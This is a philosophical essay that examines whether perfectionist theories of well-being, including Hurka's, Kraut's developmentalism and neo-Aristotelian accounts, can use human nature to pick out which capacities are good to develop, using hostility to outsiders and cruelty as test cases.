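These difficulties lead Kitcher to offer perfectionists a choice. They can give a value-free account of the human essence, using only facts that someone could accept without any view about what is worth doing. But then nothing guarantees that the essential properties will be good ones to develop, and Kitcher argues that some of them won't be. Alternatively, perfectionists can let their judgments of value shape the account, which will give them the properties they want but make the theory circular, for the reason George Sher gave. In a later survey, *Biology and ethics* (2006), Kitcher puts Hurka among those who begin with a philosophical view and then look to biology for support.

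Kitcher intends this as a problem for more than Hurka's book. In his reply, *Virtue and the Reductivist Challenge* (2000), Michael Byron reconstructs the argument in three steps: objectivist moral theories must take a certain explanatory form; any theory that takes this form fails on its own terms; so objectivism can't be satisfactory. Objectivism is roughly the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks of them. Byron points out that the shortcomings of Hurka's theory don't show that objectivism fails, but he adds that it would be uncharitable to accuse Kitcher of generalising so hastily.

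So the argument against objectivism depends on the claim about explanatory form. An objective list theorist can reject this claim by saying that knowledge is good for people but that nothing about human nature makes it good. A perfectionist in the narrow sense can't say this, because her view is that human nature explains the goods. Even if Kitcher is wrong about objectivism in general, Hurka still has to answer him.

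Gilabert replies that perfectionists can rely on value judgments throughout without arguing in a circle, because the judgments are of two kinds. One is that a capacity for impartial moral judgment, for example, is worth having. The other is that a particular person should exercise it by becoming a judge or a political activist. The value of the capacity helps to explain why exercising it is good for her, and the benefit to her is evidence that the capacity is valuable.

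This is coherent, but it gives human nature no role. Gilabert accepts that and recommends dropping human nature from the theory altogether. On his view, someone who can reason should develop that power even if other people lack it, and we might have reason to give ourselves the night vision of cats if we could. His proposal avoids Kitcher's choice by giving up the explanation that Hurka wanted. It includes reasoning among our valuable capacities but doesn't explain why reasoning is valuable.

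### An essence inside the organism

A few philosophers deny Hull's first premise. Michael Devitt and Stephen Boulter hold that the members of a species share developmental resources that are intrinsic to each organism, make it a member of the species and explain what it is like. Kronfeldner and her co-authors interpret this view as an inference to the best explanation. Humans generally walk on two legs, speak and plan ahead, and it is natural to think that something they have in common explains this. Devitt also gives history a role, arguing in *Biological Essentialism* (2023) that what is essential to an individual organism is partly intrinsic and partly historical.

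Kronfeldner and colleagues reply that common descent already explains why humans resemble one another, just as it explains why cousins do. Some cousins may have their grandmother's chin and others her nose, without all of them sharing any one feature. Devitt is surely right that something inside a person helps to explain why she can walk, since her ancestry doesn't itself make her legs grow. But it needn't be the same thing in everyone, because different networks of genes often produce the same visible trait.

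Kronfeldner and her co-authors discuss another attempt, by Dumsday, which starts from organisms instead of species. Dumsday argues that something is an organism because of how its parts relate to each other, which is intrinsic to it, and concludes that the essence of each kind of organism must be at least partly intrinsic. They object that human nature is supposed to be the nature of a species, and a species is a unit of evolution. Dumsday's argument could help Hurka somewhat, since he also appeals to what humans have as living things. But oak trees are organisms too, so the argument won't show that rationality is part of the human essence.

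Even if Devitt is right that humans share an intrinsic essence, that essence wouldn't solve the selection problem. If the same developmental resources explain why nearly all of us learn to speak, they presumably also help to explain why so many of us get bad backs. If nearly everyone grows up with some hostility to outsiders, they may help to explain that too. They would make many things possible, including advanced mathematics, poker and fraud. The defenders of biological essences want to explain what organisms are like, and that includes their bad traits as much as their good ones.

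### Traits that are typical and evolved

Most people who still want a scientific concept of human nature deny Hull's second premise, that natures are essences. In the simplest proposal, Edouard Machery uses "human nature" for the traits, such as language, that are typical of humans and result from evolution. These traits need not be universal or unique to humans, and people who lack one are no less human. Human nature in this sense can also change. Machery thinks that dark skin stopped being part of it about 7,000 years ago, if that is when people's skin colour began to vary.

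If psychologists found that nearly everyone, in every society, tends to distrust and dislike outsiders, and had good evidence that this tendency evolved, it would be part of human nature in Machery's sense. A perfectionist who used his definition to identify the central capacities would then have to say that developing this hostility is good for people. This isn't a fault in the definition, because a list of typical human traits would be worse if it left out prejudice and selfishness, which David Hume included in his account of human nature.

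If people instead learn the hostility from their parents and neighbours, it is not part of human nature on Machery's account, which contrasts evolved traits with those acquired by social learning. The perfectionist wants this result, but the reason for it is strange. Hating foreigners doesn't seem any better for someone who inherited the hatred than for someone who learned it.

It's also often hard to say which story is true, since learning plays a large part in how almost every human capacity develops. Samuels mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. Seeing the illusion depends quite a lot on the environment in which a person grows up, though many people had assumed that everyone sees it because of how human vision evolved.

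Advanced mathematics fails both of Machery's conditions. Most people can't do it, and those who can had to learn it. A perfectionist will reply that it is a high development of the capacity to reason, which nearly everyone has, and not a central capacity in its own right. Hurka explains the value of knowing physics in much the same way.

This reply has two problems. First, reasoning itself may not qualify. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that rational agency depends so heavily on support from other people that it is a mistake to think of it as genetically programmed. Second, the reply applies equally to hostility. Someone can develop an ordinary suspicion of strangers into an elaborate racial doctrine, with a bureaucracy to apply it. If advanced mathematics perfects everyday reasoning, it's hard to see why such a doctrine doesn't perfect everyday prejudice.

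The perfectionist also has to decide whose traits count when she asks what is typical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Homo sapiens* appeared about 150,000 years ago, but symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting may not have become widespread until about 50,000 years ago. If the capacities for planning and abstract thought spread equally late, which is uncertain, most people lacked them for about the first two thirds of the species' history.

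She could avoid this by counting only people alive now. But then what is good for someone depends on how many others are like them. Suppose a new disease left most people unable to plan more than an hour ahead. Planning would no longer be typical, so the theory would imply that it was no longer good in itself for the few who could still do it.

### Patterns across possible lives

Machery's account sorts traits into those that belong to human nature and those that don't. Ramsey calls this the "trait bin" approach and rejects it in favour of a "trait cluster" account. Each person now alive might have led many different lives, depending on where she grew up, what she ate and who taught her. Across all these lives, some traits tend to accompany or follow others, and Ramsey takes human nature to be the whole pattern of these associations. For example, children who suffer abuse are more likely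 to treat their own children aggressively, and people who breathe in benzene are more likely to develop cancer.

The pattern of how human lives can go includes mathematics, because some people become mathematicians if they have good teachers and enough time, even though few lives go that way. But it also includes hostility to outsiders, along with the conditions that produce it and the conditions in which it fades or never appears. The lives of people who learn to welcome strangers belong to the pattern on the same terms as the lives of those who learn to hate them.

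Critics complain that this account is so permissive that it is empty. Ramsey thinks they haven't fully grasped the difference between a cluster and a bin. A bin containing every trait would be uninformative, but a cluster describes which traits go together, just as a street map can show every street and still be useful. This seems a good answer if the aim is to describe human beings.

This pattern of human traits doesn't help the perfectionist, who needs to select a few traits from it. She could pick the most common and reliable ones, but this would probably favour hostility over mathematics. She could instead pick the traits that are good for people, but then she would already need to know what it is for a life to go well.

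Ramsey keeps ideals out of the definition because, if we define humans as moral creatures, we have stipulated that they are moral and can no longer discover whether it's true. He thinks the ideals people hold up as human nature are products of culture, and that the least moral human is still human. Sher keeps value out of his criterion for a similar reason.

### Mechanisms behind the patterns

Hurka's best argument for including rationality rested on how much of human behaviour rationality explains, so it didn't really need essences. Some scientific accounts of human nature also focus on explanation. Samuels identifies human nature with the mechanisms that underlie typical patterns of thought and behaviour, such as those involved in vision, memory and language. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose team compared humans with other primates, emphasises what he calls shared intentionality,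 the ability to take part with others in activities with shared goals. Kronfeldner and her co-authors compare the explanatory role of shared intentionality to the one philosophers traditionally gave to reason.

Of the scientific concepts, this one suits perfectionists best because it can account for rare excellences. Few people prove theorems, but those who do rely on memory, language and the ability to learn from others, which also explain how children learn to count. Mathematics also needs a lot of cooperation, since each mathematician starts from notation and results that other people worked out. A perfectionist can therefore treat advanced mathematics as a high development of capacities that explain much of ordinary human life, without claiming that every human being has them. This means Hurka can give up essences, perhaps without losing very much.

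However, the same mechanisms explain organised hostility. People who raid the next valley share goals and divide up the work, and they may learn whom to hate much as they learn to count. Hurka could say, as he has to say about fire-making, that hostility is only one use of a more general capacity, but so is mathematics. If psychologists discovered a separate mechanism for detecting and disliking outsiders, and it explained enough of what people do, hostility would qualify in its own right.

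None of this should trouble the scientists. Samuels leaves moral theory out of his account because scientists expect the concept of human nature to have little or no use there. Some philosophers go further and hold that it can't have any, since human nature includes both good and bad traits, and the fact that a trait belongs to it doesn't imply anything about what we should do. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, call this the Inert View and argue that it is wrong. They may be right if there is a richer conception of human nature than the scientific ones, such as the neo-Aristotelian idea that a description of a form of life already sets a standard for its members. But a psychologist who reports that hostility to outsiders is typical, has evolved and explains a good deal has not said anything in its favour.

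## Does Kraut's developmentalism select better?

Richard Kraut agrees with the scientists that a trait can be natural without having anything to recommend it. But his developmentalism, set out in *What Is Good and Why* (2007), still explains human good by people's natural powers. On this view, it is good for a living thing to flourish, which it does by growing, maturing and making full use of the powers it naturally has early in life, provided conditions are favourable. A person flourishes by developing her cognitive, emotional, sensory, social and physical powers and enjoying their use, and whatever stunts them is bad for her.

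Kraut doesn't claim that these powers are essential to being human or that other animals lack them, so he avoids most of the objections to Hurka's criterion and to Aristotle's. Newborns can't reason, which was awkward for Hurka, but Kraut requires only the beginnings of that power, which newborns have. He still has a selection problem, though, because people naturally have many powers, including powers to deceive, bully and kill.

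### From plants and animals to people

Kraut's argument starts from the phrase "good for", which Hurka distrusts. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kraut thinks something is good for a living thing if it suits that thing and serves it well. He thinks the phrase means the same whether applied to a ficus, a poodle or a daughter, although different things suit each of them. Plants have no point of view, so "good for" can't mean good from the point of view of whoever benefits.

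Kraut holds that what suits a living thing is whatever produces its flourishing or is part of it. The idea of flourishing is partly descriptive, since a botanist can find out how a ficus grows, and partly evaluative, since it would be very odd to say that flourishing is bad for a ficus.

He then uses young children to argue against desire theorists, who have to say which of a toddler's desires determine her good. The desires she has are poor candidates. The reviewer observes that toddlers want to swallow marbles and throw themselves from great heights. Plans and long-term goals might be better candidates, but she doesn't have any yet. Her parents are shaping what she will come to want, and they do this for her good, so they must have some idea of her good that doesn't come from her desires.

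Suppose a girl spends her childhood alone in a comfortable room, watching cartoons she enjoys, and never learns to talk. She may be content and have everything she wants, because she has learned to want very little. A strength of developmentalism is that it implies her life is going badly, and explains why, without relying on a separate judgment about the value of conversation.

Mark LeBar notes in *Development and Reasons* that Kraut identifies the powers worth developing by looking at how children grow, and especially at ordinary judgments about when they are growing up well or badly. People disagree much less about these judgments than about what adults should do with their lives, but they are still value judgments. Parents who teach a boy to read and to stop biting his sister are developing one of his natural powers and discouraging another, though biting probably came to him more naturally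 than reading.

### Why natural powers need not be good

Kraut denies that whatever nature gives us must be good for us, so he doesn't argue that developing certain powers must benefit us because we have them as children. David Sobel (2010), in *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, quotes the passages in which Kraut explains his method. Kraut begins with common beliefs about what is good, tries to put them in order, and finds that the idea of an inherent power waiting to be developed organises them best. He therefore presents the importance of natural powers as a result of his inquiry, not an assumption.

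In a review of *What Is Good and Why*, Turton doubts that this is enough. Nobody can check every case of something good for a living thing, and Turton offers one he thinks Kraut missed. If he built wings for his cat and taught it to use them safely, the cat could catch more birds and escape the dog next door. Flying would be good for the cat, but cats have no natural power of flight.

Kraut could answer that flying benefits the cat by helping him hunt and keep safe, which are both natural to him. The example is harder for Kraut if the cat simply loves flying. Kraut might then say that the cat is using his natural powers of balance, sight and movement in a new way, as people do when they ski. That reply is sensible, but if flying can be a use of a cat's natural powers, it is hard to think of anything a cat could do that wouldn't be.

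### The enjoyment condition

Kraut also holds that something can be good for a person only if they enjoy it. According to Fletcher's (2009) review of *What is Good and Why*, Kraut adopts this as a "plausible working hypothesis". On this view, a woman who masters the piano but hates every minute of playing gets no good from the playing in itself, however complex the pieces are. Hurka's theory, by contrast, implies that her achievement is good whether or not she enjoys it.

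Kraut can also explain why Bertie Wooster's afternoon at his club was good for him. Throwing cards into a hat takes a good eye and a steady hand, so Bertie was making modest use of his sensory and physical powers, and he enjoyed it.

But the comparison with plants doesn't support the enjoyment condition. Sunlight is good for an oak, though the oak enjoys nothing. Sobel points out that Kraut argues for the condition before he sets out developmentalism, and independently of it. Butler (2023), in *The Place of Pleasure in Neo-Aristotelian Ethics*, thinks that neo-Aristotelians should drop the condition, partly because it makes the developmental account less general. Kraut could reply that only creatures capable of enjoyment need to enjoy what is good for them. This seems reasonable, but nothing we know about oaks supports it.

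It is also unclear how much enjoyment should matter in Kraut's theory. Sobel imagines someone who likes pistachio ice cream but loves chocolate, when neither is healthier. Anyone would say that chocolate is better for him. Kraut can't explain this, because both flavours meet the condition and he resists tying the size of the benefit to how much a person likes something. Sobel adds that the same problem arises in choosing between two professions or two potential spouses. Kraut could say that more enjoyment means more benefit, but developmentalism itself gives him no clear reason to make or refuse this change.

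### Destructive powers

The head of the interrogation department, who was a problem for Hurka, seems to meet all of Kraut's conditions. He has developed his cognitive powers, he works closely with his staff, and he enjoys what he does. Hurka accepts that the interrogator's life contains an achievement. Kraut finds "no plausibility in the idea" that enjoying the destructive use of one's powers is in itself good for a person. He denies that people who enjoy this are counterexamples to developmentalism, which he takes to be only a generalization about what is good for us.

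Most people will agree with Kraut's verdict on the cases, but it doesn't come from developmentalism. Sobel observes that Kraut doesn't try to derive it from what is good for living things in general. Kraut says only that when we think about whether such activity benefits anyone, we can "see no merit" in the idea. Fletcher thinks calling developmentalism a generalization makes it a weaker theory than Kraut sometimes suggests.

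If enjoying the use of a natural power is what makes learning good for someone, it should make cruelty good for the interrogator too, unless something prevents it. Kraut needs to say what that is, even if his claim is only a generalization that allows exceptions. "Birds fly" is a good generalization even though penguins don't, but because penguins are birds too, being a bird can't fully explain why robins fly. We also have to mention their wings and how light they are. If Kraut answers that cruelty is a bad use of one's powers, he is again using a value judgment to select capacities.

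Kraut also has more at stake than Hurka. He denies that moral rightness gives us reasons distinct from those given by facts about what is good or bad for someone. Kraut (2008), in discussing philosophy as a guide to well-being, considers Rawls, whose view of well-being allows that owning slaves could be good for the owner. Rawls responds by giving rightness priority over goodness, so that the owner's benefit counts for nothing. Kraut rejects this priority, so if cruelty were good for the cruel person, it seems he would have to treat that as some reason in its favour. He could add that the harm to the victims always outweighs it, but his position is simpler if cruelty does the cruel person no good. This may explain why he is so firm about cruelty, but it isn't an argument from natural powers.

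### Trivial skills

Kraut complains that desire theorists count fulfilling any desire, however pointless, as good for the person who has it. Fletcher thinks a similar objection applies to Kraut. The man who counts blades of grass uses his eyes, his memory and a little arithmetic, and he may enjoy it very much. Kahane (2007), in *Meditations on the flourishing and the fallen*, also doubts that developmentalism does better than its rivals, since it seems to imply that we should develop whatever capacities nature gave us. Fletcher says that Kraut could accept that every enjoyable exercise of our powers is good for us, but that Kraut doesn't defend this claim.

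Developmentalism gives Kraut a better answer here than it did about cruelty. He can accept that counting grass does the man some good, but add that flourishing involves making full use of one's powers, and that this uses very little of an adult's mind.

Kraut discusses a similar case in his Tanner Lectures, *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017). A three-year-old asks for a machine that will give her the uninterrupted taste of chocolate cake, and every two years she chooses it again. Kraut thinks the taste is a perfectly good experience but that she is living badly because her experience is so narrow. He also says the best things in life become fully available only once our powers have matured. By the time of the lectures he had adopted a different theory of well-being, but this part of them fits developmentalism well.

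"Full use" is less helpful with trivial activities that are very demanding. Someone who memorises thousands of digits of pi probably uses her memory more fully than most historians do. A champion speed-eater has trained a natural physical power almost to its limit. Kraut can't discount this skill for being physical, since he thinks that cognitive, affective, social and physical powers have roughly equal weight. He might say that speed-eating leaves the man's other powers idle, but much serious scholarship also leaves other powers idle.

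### Simulated love

Kraut also discusses a man who believes that a woman loves him when she is only pretending, perfectly convincingly. Kraut concludes that this isn't good for the man because it doesn't develop the powers involved in love, just as imagining that you are exercising doesn't develop your muscles.

Sobel casts Meryl Streep as the woman and argues that the comparison fails. The man might well become a better partner by living with her, and he might do much better in his next relationship, with someone who does love him. He is more like a boxer who still learns to box when his sparring partner only pretends to be angry than like a man who only imagines doing press-ups.

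Kraut says that what is good for the man is "to perceive with pleasure that he is loved", which he can't do, because he isn't loved. But this doesn't explain why he has to perceive it rather than just have good reason to believe it. Like the historian with the forged charter, he uses his powers as well as he would if things were as they seem. Sobel accepts that Kraut's conclusion may be true, but sees no convincing reason to think that it follows from developmentalism.

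Kraut later changed his mind about illusions. In the Tanner Lectures he defends experientialism, the view that only conscious experiences are good for us in themselves, though he treats pleasure as one element of a good experience among others. He lists feelings of loving and being loved among the things that make a life go well, and leaves the problem of false friends as "unfinished business". Theunissen (2023) reports in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being* that Kraut takes a position on this in *The Quality of Life* (2018), the book that came out of the lectures, where he denies that your friends' really caring for you makes any difference to the quality of your life.

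In the lectures Kraut still thinks that a good adult life involves regularly exercising powers that have matured through education and training. So he seems to have kept the idea of development while giving up his verdict on the deceived man. This makes Sobel's doubt more plausible, but it doesn't prove that the verdict never followed from developmentalism, because Kraut also changed his view of why activity matters. According to Theunissen, he now values activity only for the experiences it brings.

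In his review of Kraut's later book, *The Quality of Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Jeff McMahan agrees that tasting food, playing chess or listening to music could be just as good, or almost as good, if the experience were an illusion. But he can't accept this about loving and being loved by people who don't exist. He suspects that the disagreement rests on basic convictions that neither side can argue for further. His conviction doesn't depend on any claim about natural powers, and it is hard to see how such a claim could settle the matter.

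### Pain as a malfunction

Pain is a problem for developmentalism because it is plainly bad for people even when it doesn't stunt any of their powers. Kraut tries to explain this by treating pain as a disorder of the senses. He notes that diseases often cause pain, and suggests that many unpleasant sensations, such as nausea, dizziness and chills, are pathologies of the sensory system. If he is right, pain is bad for us in roughly the way that disease is bad for any living thing.

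Sobel thinks this is the right kind of argument for Kraut to make, since disease is a good candidate for something that is bad for every species. But he says Kraut confuses the disease with its effects. When someone's infected tooth hurts, the tooth is diseased, but his senses are responding as they should. Feeling nothing might even be a separate disorder. Fletcher makes the same point with a healthy person. If you poke him with a stick and it hurts, his senses are working perfectly.

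Fletcher also finds a circularity in the argument. Kraut says that when we are in pain the sensory system is not functioning as it should "from the point of view of our well-being". This suggests that our senses count as disordered because they are producing bad sensations. But then the badness of the sensation explains the disorder, and Kraut needed the explanation to go the other way. Kahane simply finds the idea of "sensory unflourishing" artificial. Kraut is surely right that pain is bad for us, but his theory doesn't explain why. (Other perfectionists have tried different explanations, such as treating pain as a failure to achieve some goal.)

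### Three ways to use intuitions

In these cases Kraut often seems to know the answer before he consults the theory. Sobel asks whether developmentalism can still explain why things are good for us, and distinguishes three ways the theory could relate to our intuitions.

On what Sobel calls the Top-Down model, the theorist identifies the relevant human powers without consulting intuitions about what is good for people. She might compare humans with plants and other animals, or begin with an account of the essential parts of the human soul. She checks only afterwards whether developing these powers yields the things we already think are good. If it does, the match is impressive, because she didn't choose the powers to get it. Sobel thinks that Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse proceed in something like this way. Hursthouse, for example, evaluates living things partly by how well they survive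 and reproduce. But Kraut doesn't argue like this when he requires enjoyment or excludes destructive powers.

On the Bottom-Up model, the theorist starts with her intuitions and describes the powers in whatever way fits them. Kraut handles many cases like this. But a theory built to match our intuitions can't explain or support them. If you draw a curve through every point on a graph, its fit is no evidence that it is the right curve.

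Reflective Equilibrium combines the two. The theorist lets both her intuitions and her account of living things, or of the soul, shape her account of the powers, and adjusts each until they fit together. Sobel doesn't object to this method and thinks it is the best hope for Kraut's theory. Intuitions can strongly influence the account of the powers, as long as something independent of them influences it too.

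Sobel objects that Kraut's theory depends too much on Kraut's own intuitions. Kraut doesn't say how to identify the relevant powers of a species, or what the human powers he favours have in common. He gives these powers roughly equal weight, saying only that there is no reason to think they differ, although he could have tried to argue for this from his account of the soul. The idea of developing natural powers is so vague that it is compatible even with the desire theories Kraut attacks, since forming preferences and trying to satisfy them is one of our natural powers. Sobel concludes that Kraut has in effect given a list of goods without a theory of what they have in common. Kahane had a similar impression, and thought that Kraut relied mostly on his arguments and examples about particular goods.

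Kraut might reply that nobody should expect a complete list. He says in the Tanner Lectures that someone who held that well-being consisted only in reading good novels wouldn't need to list them all, since people keep writing more. A rough standard for judging novels would be enough. That seems right, but Sobel is also asking for the rough standard, and "it develops a natural power" isn't an adequate one if it doesn't exclude cruelty.

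This criticism has limits. Sobel doesn't deny that Kraut's finished view has plenty of content, and the idea of development helps on its own in some cases, such as that of the girl with the cartoons. But the idea seems more useful for explaining what it is to lack a power than for determining which uses of a power are good.

### Reason as one power among many

LeBar thinks Kraut went wrong by putting reason on the same footing as our other powers. For Aristotle and the other ancients, practical wisdom, the ability to recognise and respond to reasons, directs those other powers. Human nature leaves open many ways of developing, so part of developing well is learning to choose among them.

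LeBar also thinks Kraut breaks the connection between what is good for people and what they have reason to do. Kraut says that our reasons for acting always come from what is good or bad for someone, but he has no general account of whose good gives us reasons. He rejects the view that we should promote everyone's good impartially, and even thinks it's acceptable for a person to care about his own good only as a means to helping others. He thinks philosophy can't tell us whom to serve, so we have to rely on common sense and on our roles, such as parent or doctor. LeBar asks why we have reason to take on these roles.

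LeBar adds that developmentalism can't explain some of the claims people have on each other. Suppose a builder breaks his promise to a customer, and she ends up better off than if he had kept it. She may still have a complaint, and LeBar argues that we can't explain it by looking only at what is good for her.

LeBar's suggestion that practical wisdom should direct our other powers might help with the selection problem, though he isn't trying to solve it. If developing a power properly means using it as a wise person would, then the interrogator hasn't developed his powers properly, however skilled he is. This would give "properly" some content that Kraut doesn't supply. But Kraut would then need an account of wisdom, and if wisdom includes knowing which activities are good for people, his view would be circular. George Sher's appeal to weighty reasons had much the same difficulty.

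### A pattern for all living things

Kraut's best reply to Sobel is that developmentalism gains support from its generality. He argues that a theory has an advantage if it fits human well-being into a framework that applies to the whole natural world, rather than giving "good for" one meaning for humans and another for every other creature. On Kraut's view, sunlight is good for a sapling, running is good for a foal and conversation is good for a two-year-old because each helps a young living thing to develop or use its natural powers. Hedonists and desire theorists can't explain why sunlight is good for the sapling. This reply also seems to provide what Sobel was asking for, since our beliefs about saplings and foals are independent of our beliefs about what is good for people.

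How much support this gives depends on how close the analogy is. Sobel thinks any sensible theory of human good has to focus much more on the mind than a theory of plant good would, and that Kraut never says exactly what the two have in common. Arpaly (2013), reviewing Kraut's *Against Absolute Goodness*, asks in what sense it is good that people flourish, when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does. Kraut can answer that rain is good for crabgrass even if nobody has any reason to care. But then the general pattern doesn't explain why we should care about what is good for people.

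Even if we accept the pattern, destructive powers seem as good for other living things to develop as any other powers. A cuckoo chick flourishes by pushing the other eggs out of the nest. A kitten that never learns to kill has failed to develop an important natural power, and cats seem to enjoy killing even when they aren't hungry. Human beings also have destructive powers, which appear early and improve with practice. Going only by the pattern, we should expect developing them to be good for us, at least if we enjoy it. Kraut denies this, so he is making an exception to the pattern that was supposed to support his theory.

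Kraut might be able to explain the exception by pointing out that we are social animals. He writes that a good wolf acts in ways that are good for itself or for other members of its pack. A wolf that savaged its own pack would fail to use its social powers properly, and might soon have no pack to hunt with. Human beings depend on one another even more than wolves do, so perhaps cruelty is bad for us because it stunts our social powers. This would be an argument from the nature of living things, and it seems quite plausible in the case of a man who terrorises his family.

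But wolves also kill wolves from other packs, and chimpanzees join together to raid their neighbours. This takes cooperation, so they aren't neglecting their social powers. The interrogator may likewise be a good colleague and a loving father. If we went by wolves and chimpanzees, we would conclude that cruelty to outsiders is one of the things our social powers are for. Kraut is probably right that cruelty does the interrogator no good, but he didn't reach that conclusion by looking at other animals.

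## Does another conception of our nature solve the problem?

If comparing humans with wolves and chimpanzees can't show that cruelty does a person no good, perfectionists may have been using the wrong conception of human nature. Neo-Aristotelians such as Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse think that an ordinary description of how a species lives already contains a standard for its members. Others, including David Brink and Dale Dorsey, agree that our good depends on what we are but deny that being human is the relevant fact about us.

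### Describing a form of life

Michael Thompson (2004), in *Apprehending Human Form*, explains how a description could contain a standard. He imagines a jellyfish expert who finds a tiny specimen on a distant reef, with many mouths and very short tentacles. She takes it for a deformed member of a known species, the cross jelly. Then she finds more like it, some on another reef many miles away, and realises they are a new species, which she names the umbrella jelly. The first specimen hasn't changed, but she now judges that it was healthy all along, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles.

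Her monograph will contain sentences such as "The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". Thompson calls these natural-historical judgments, and "wolves hunt in packs" is another. In an earlier essay, *The Representation of Life*, Thompson describes a nature documentary whose narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs, while the camera shows one bobcat with three. If those cubs died of distemper, the crew could film a different family later in the summer without deceiving anyone, because the film is about bobcats in general.

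Natural-historical judgments can be true of a species even when most of its members don't fit them, so they aren't statistical claims. For example, mayflies breed shortly before they die, although most mayflies die long before breeding. These judgments also aren't universal laws, because they allow exceptions. Human beings shed their milk teeth, but some people keep a few. Nor are they definitions, since wolves hunt in packs but a wolf that hunts alone is still a wolf.

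One might try to turn them into laws by adding "unless something interferes". Thompson replies that we can't tell what counts as interference until we know how the species lives. A bobcat cub left alone will starve, while a caterpillar left alone starts eating. Nobody thinks a mother bobcat interferes with her cubs' development by nursing them, but that is because we already know that bobcats nurse their young.

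Anyone who knows that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles can see that a specimen with 140 is missing some. Thompson argues that this inference does not depend on a hidden "ought" in the original sentence. We could rephrase "the horse has four legs" as "a properly constituted horse has four legs", but to explain "properly constituted" we would have to say how horses live, so the rephrasing would gain us nothing. If he is right, we can get a standard for living things from a factual description of them, which is very nearly what reductive perfectionists hoped for.

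This approach also avoids much of the trouble with biological essences. The expert's monograph doesn't set conditions for belonging to the species or make claims about evolution. A student dissecting a frog might ask why the heart contracts and learn that it circulates the blood. That answer is about how frogs live, not how their ancestors came to have hearts. Some critics suspect that these descriptions are only folk biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are also prone to ascribe purposes and essences to races and genders, and that this tendency is no evidence that such essences exist.

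### Good human beings

Foot applied this way of thinking to ethics in *Natural Goodness* (2001). As Thompson explains her view, practical reason is a faculty like sight or memory, and we judge whether someone's faculty is sound by the standard of their species. Human eyes that can't see a tomato ripening are defective, though a cat's eyes that can't are not. If acting justly is part of how human beings live, then a person who gives no weight to other people's claims has a defective will, much as a colour-blind person has defective sight. The interrogator from the earlier sections is then a defective human being, however skilled he is.

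Hursthouse gives a more definite account in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). A plant flourishes if its parts and operations serve two ends, its own survival and the continuance of its species. For social animals she adds a third end, characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain, and a fourth, the good functioning of the group. Human beings can also reason, so they flourish when they do what they correctly take themselves to have reason to do, provided they still foster the four ends.

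Foot and Hursthouse are mainly asking what makes someone a good human being, whereas a theory of well-being has to explain what makes a life good for the person living it. The answers to these questions can differ. A female octopus typically stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies around the time they hatch. She has done well what octopuses do, but it would be odd to say that starving was good for her. To get a theory of well-being from Foot's and Hursthouse's views, a perfectionist needs the further premise that living as a good member of one's kind benefits the one who does it.

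Aristotle accepted something like this premise, and Foot comes close to it in an essay on euthanasia that Thompson quotes. She suggests that "life coming up to some standard of normality" is a good for a human being, an animal or a plant, but that merely being alive is not. Even if we grant the premise, we still have to find out which traits belong to the standard.

### Does hostility belong in the description?

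Thompson's descriptions of the human form of life aren't about evolution, so evidence that hostility to outsiders evolved is not enough to make it part of that form of life. This seems to improve on the biological accounts, on which any typical and evolved trait belongs to human nature. But we need to know what makes a trait part of the description.

The jellyfish expert looks at many specimens and works out how their parts and activities fit together. A visitor from another planet could study us in the same way. She would find people in almost every region banding together, distrusting strangers and fighting their neighbours. She might also see how the fighting protects land and binds each group together. She could then write "human beings unite against strangers" as confidently as we say that wolves hunt in packs. By the reasoning about the tentacles, a person who welcomed everyone would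 be missing something.

Thompson answers that we don't know our own form of life only by observing it. A man who gets up from the kitchen table holding a camera knows that he is taking it upstairs before anyone, including him, could have observed it. People also know without observation that they are in pain or thinking. Thompson argues that only a creature whose form of life includes pain or thought can be in pain or think, so each of us knows a few general truths about human beings without observation. He suggests that ethical knowledge may be similar. When we judge that cruelty is unreasonable, we may be expressing a sound human understanding instead of reporting on what most humans do.

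This removes one objection, which is all Thompson set out to do, and he says he isn't offering a positive argument for the neo-Aristotelian view. But people rarely disagree about whether one of them is in pain, and they often disagree about justice. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that justice is a mere convention that cripples people who are strong by nature. Thompson points out that Callicles could accept the neo-Aristotelian account of what such judgments mean and add that the just person is the stunted one. So Foot and Callicles disagree about what belongs in the description of human life, and they need some way to settle it.

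Thompson acknowledges that we can judge what is characteristic of human beings, in matters of practical thought and upbringing, only by applying our own fundamental practical judgments. Those judgments come from each person's upbringing and reflection. So we would exclude cruelty from the human form of life because we already think it is unreasonable. The philosopher Tim Lewens has raised a more general worry, that it is unclear what makes some natural-historical judgments true and competing ones false. With jellyfish, we can at least make further observations.

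Martha Nussbaum accepts this consequence openly. She calls her conception of human nature "internal and evaluative", and holds that we have to use ethical reflection to decide which beings are fully human. The Stanford Encyclopedia reasonably asks what the concept of human nature then contributes. It seems to contribute very little to a perfectionist's explanation of why knowledge and friendship are good for us.

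Hursthouse's four ends have more content of their own, so we can apply them without first deciding what is good. The interrogator does rather well by them, since he survives, has children, enjoys his life and makes himself useful to his group. The suffering of people outside the group doesn't obviously count against him. According to the encyclopedia, Hursthouse's constraint makes impersonal benevolence, meaning equal concern for everyone, unlikely to be a virtue. Some people will accept that, since they think it right to care more about one's own family and friends. But the four ends then count against equal concern for strangers more clearly than against torturing them, which is awkward.

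Hursthouse can reply that human beings flourish only if they do what they correctly take themselves to have reason to do, and that nobody has good reason to torture prisoners. This gives the right result, but it depends on the word "correctly" and so, like George Sher's appeal to weighty reasons, requires a theory of reasons that the description of the species doesn't supply.

### People who differ from the pattern

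The neo-Aristotelians have a better answer than Hurka to one of Kitcher's objections. A jelly that has lost a tentacle is still an umbrella jelly, and a person who can't reason or walk is still human, so they don't have to call anyone "almost-human". But on their view some of these people are defective human beings, so the view is directly open to the complaint that talk of human nature stigmatises people with unusual traits.

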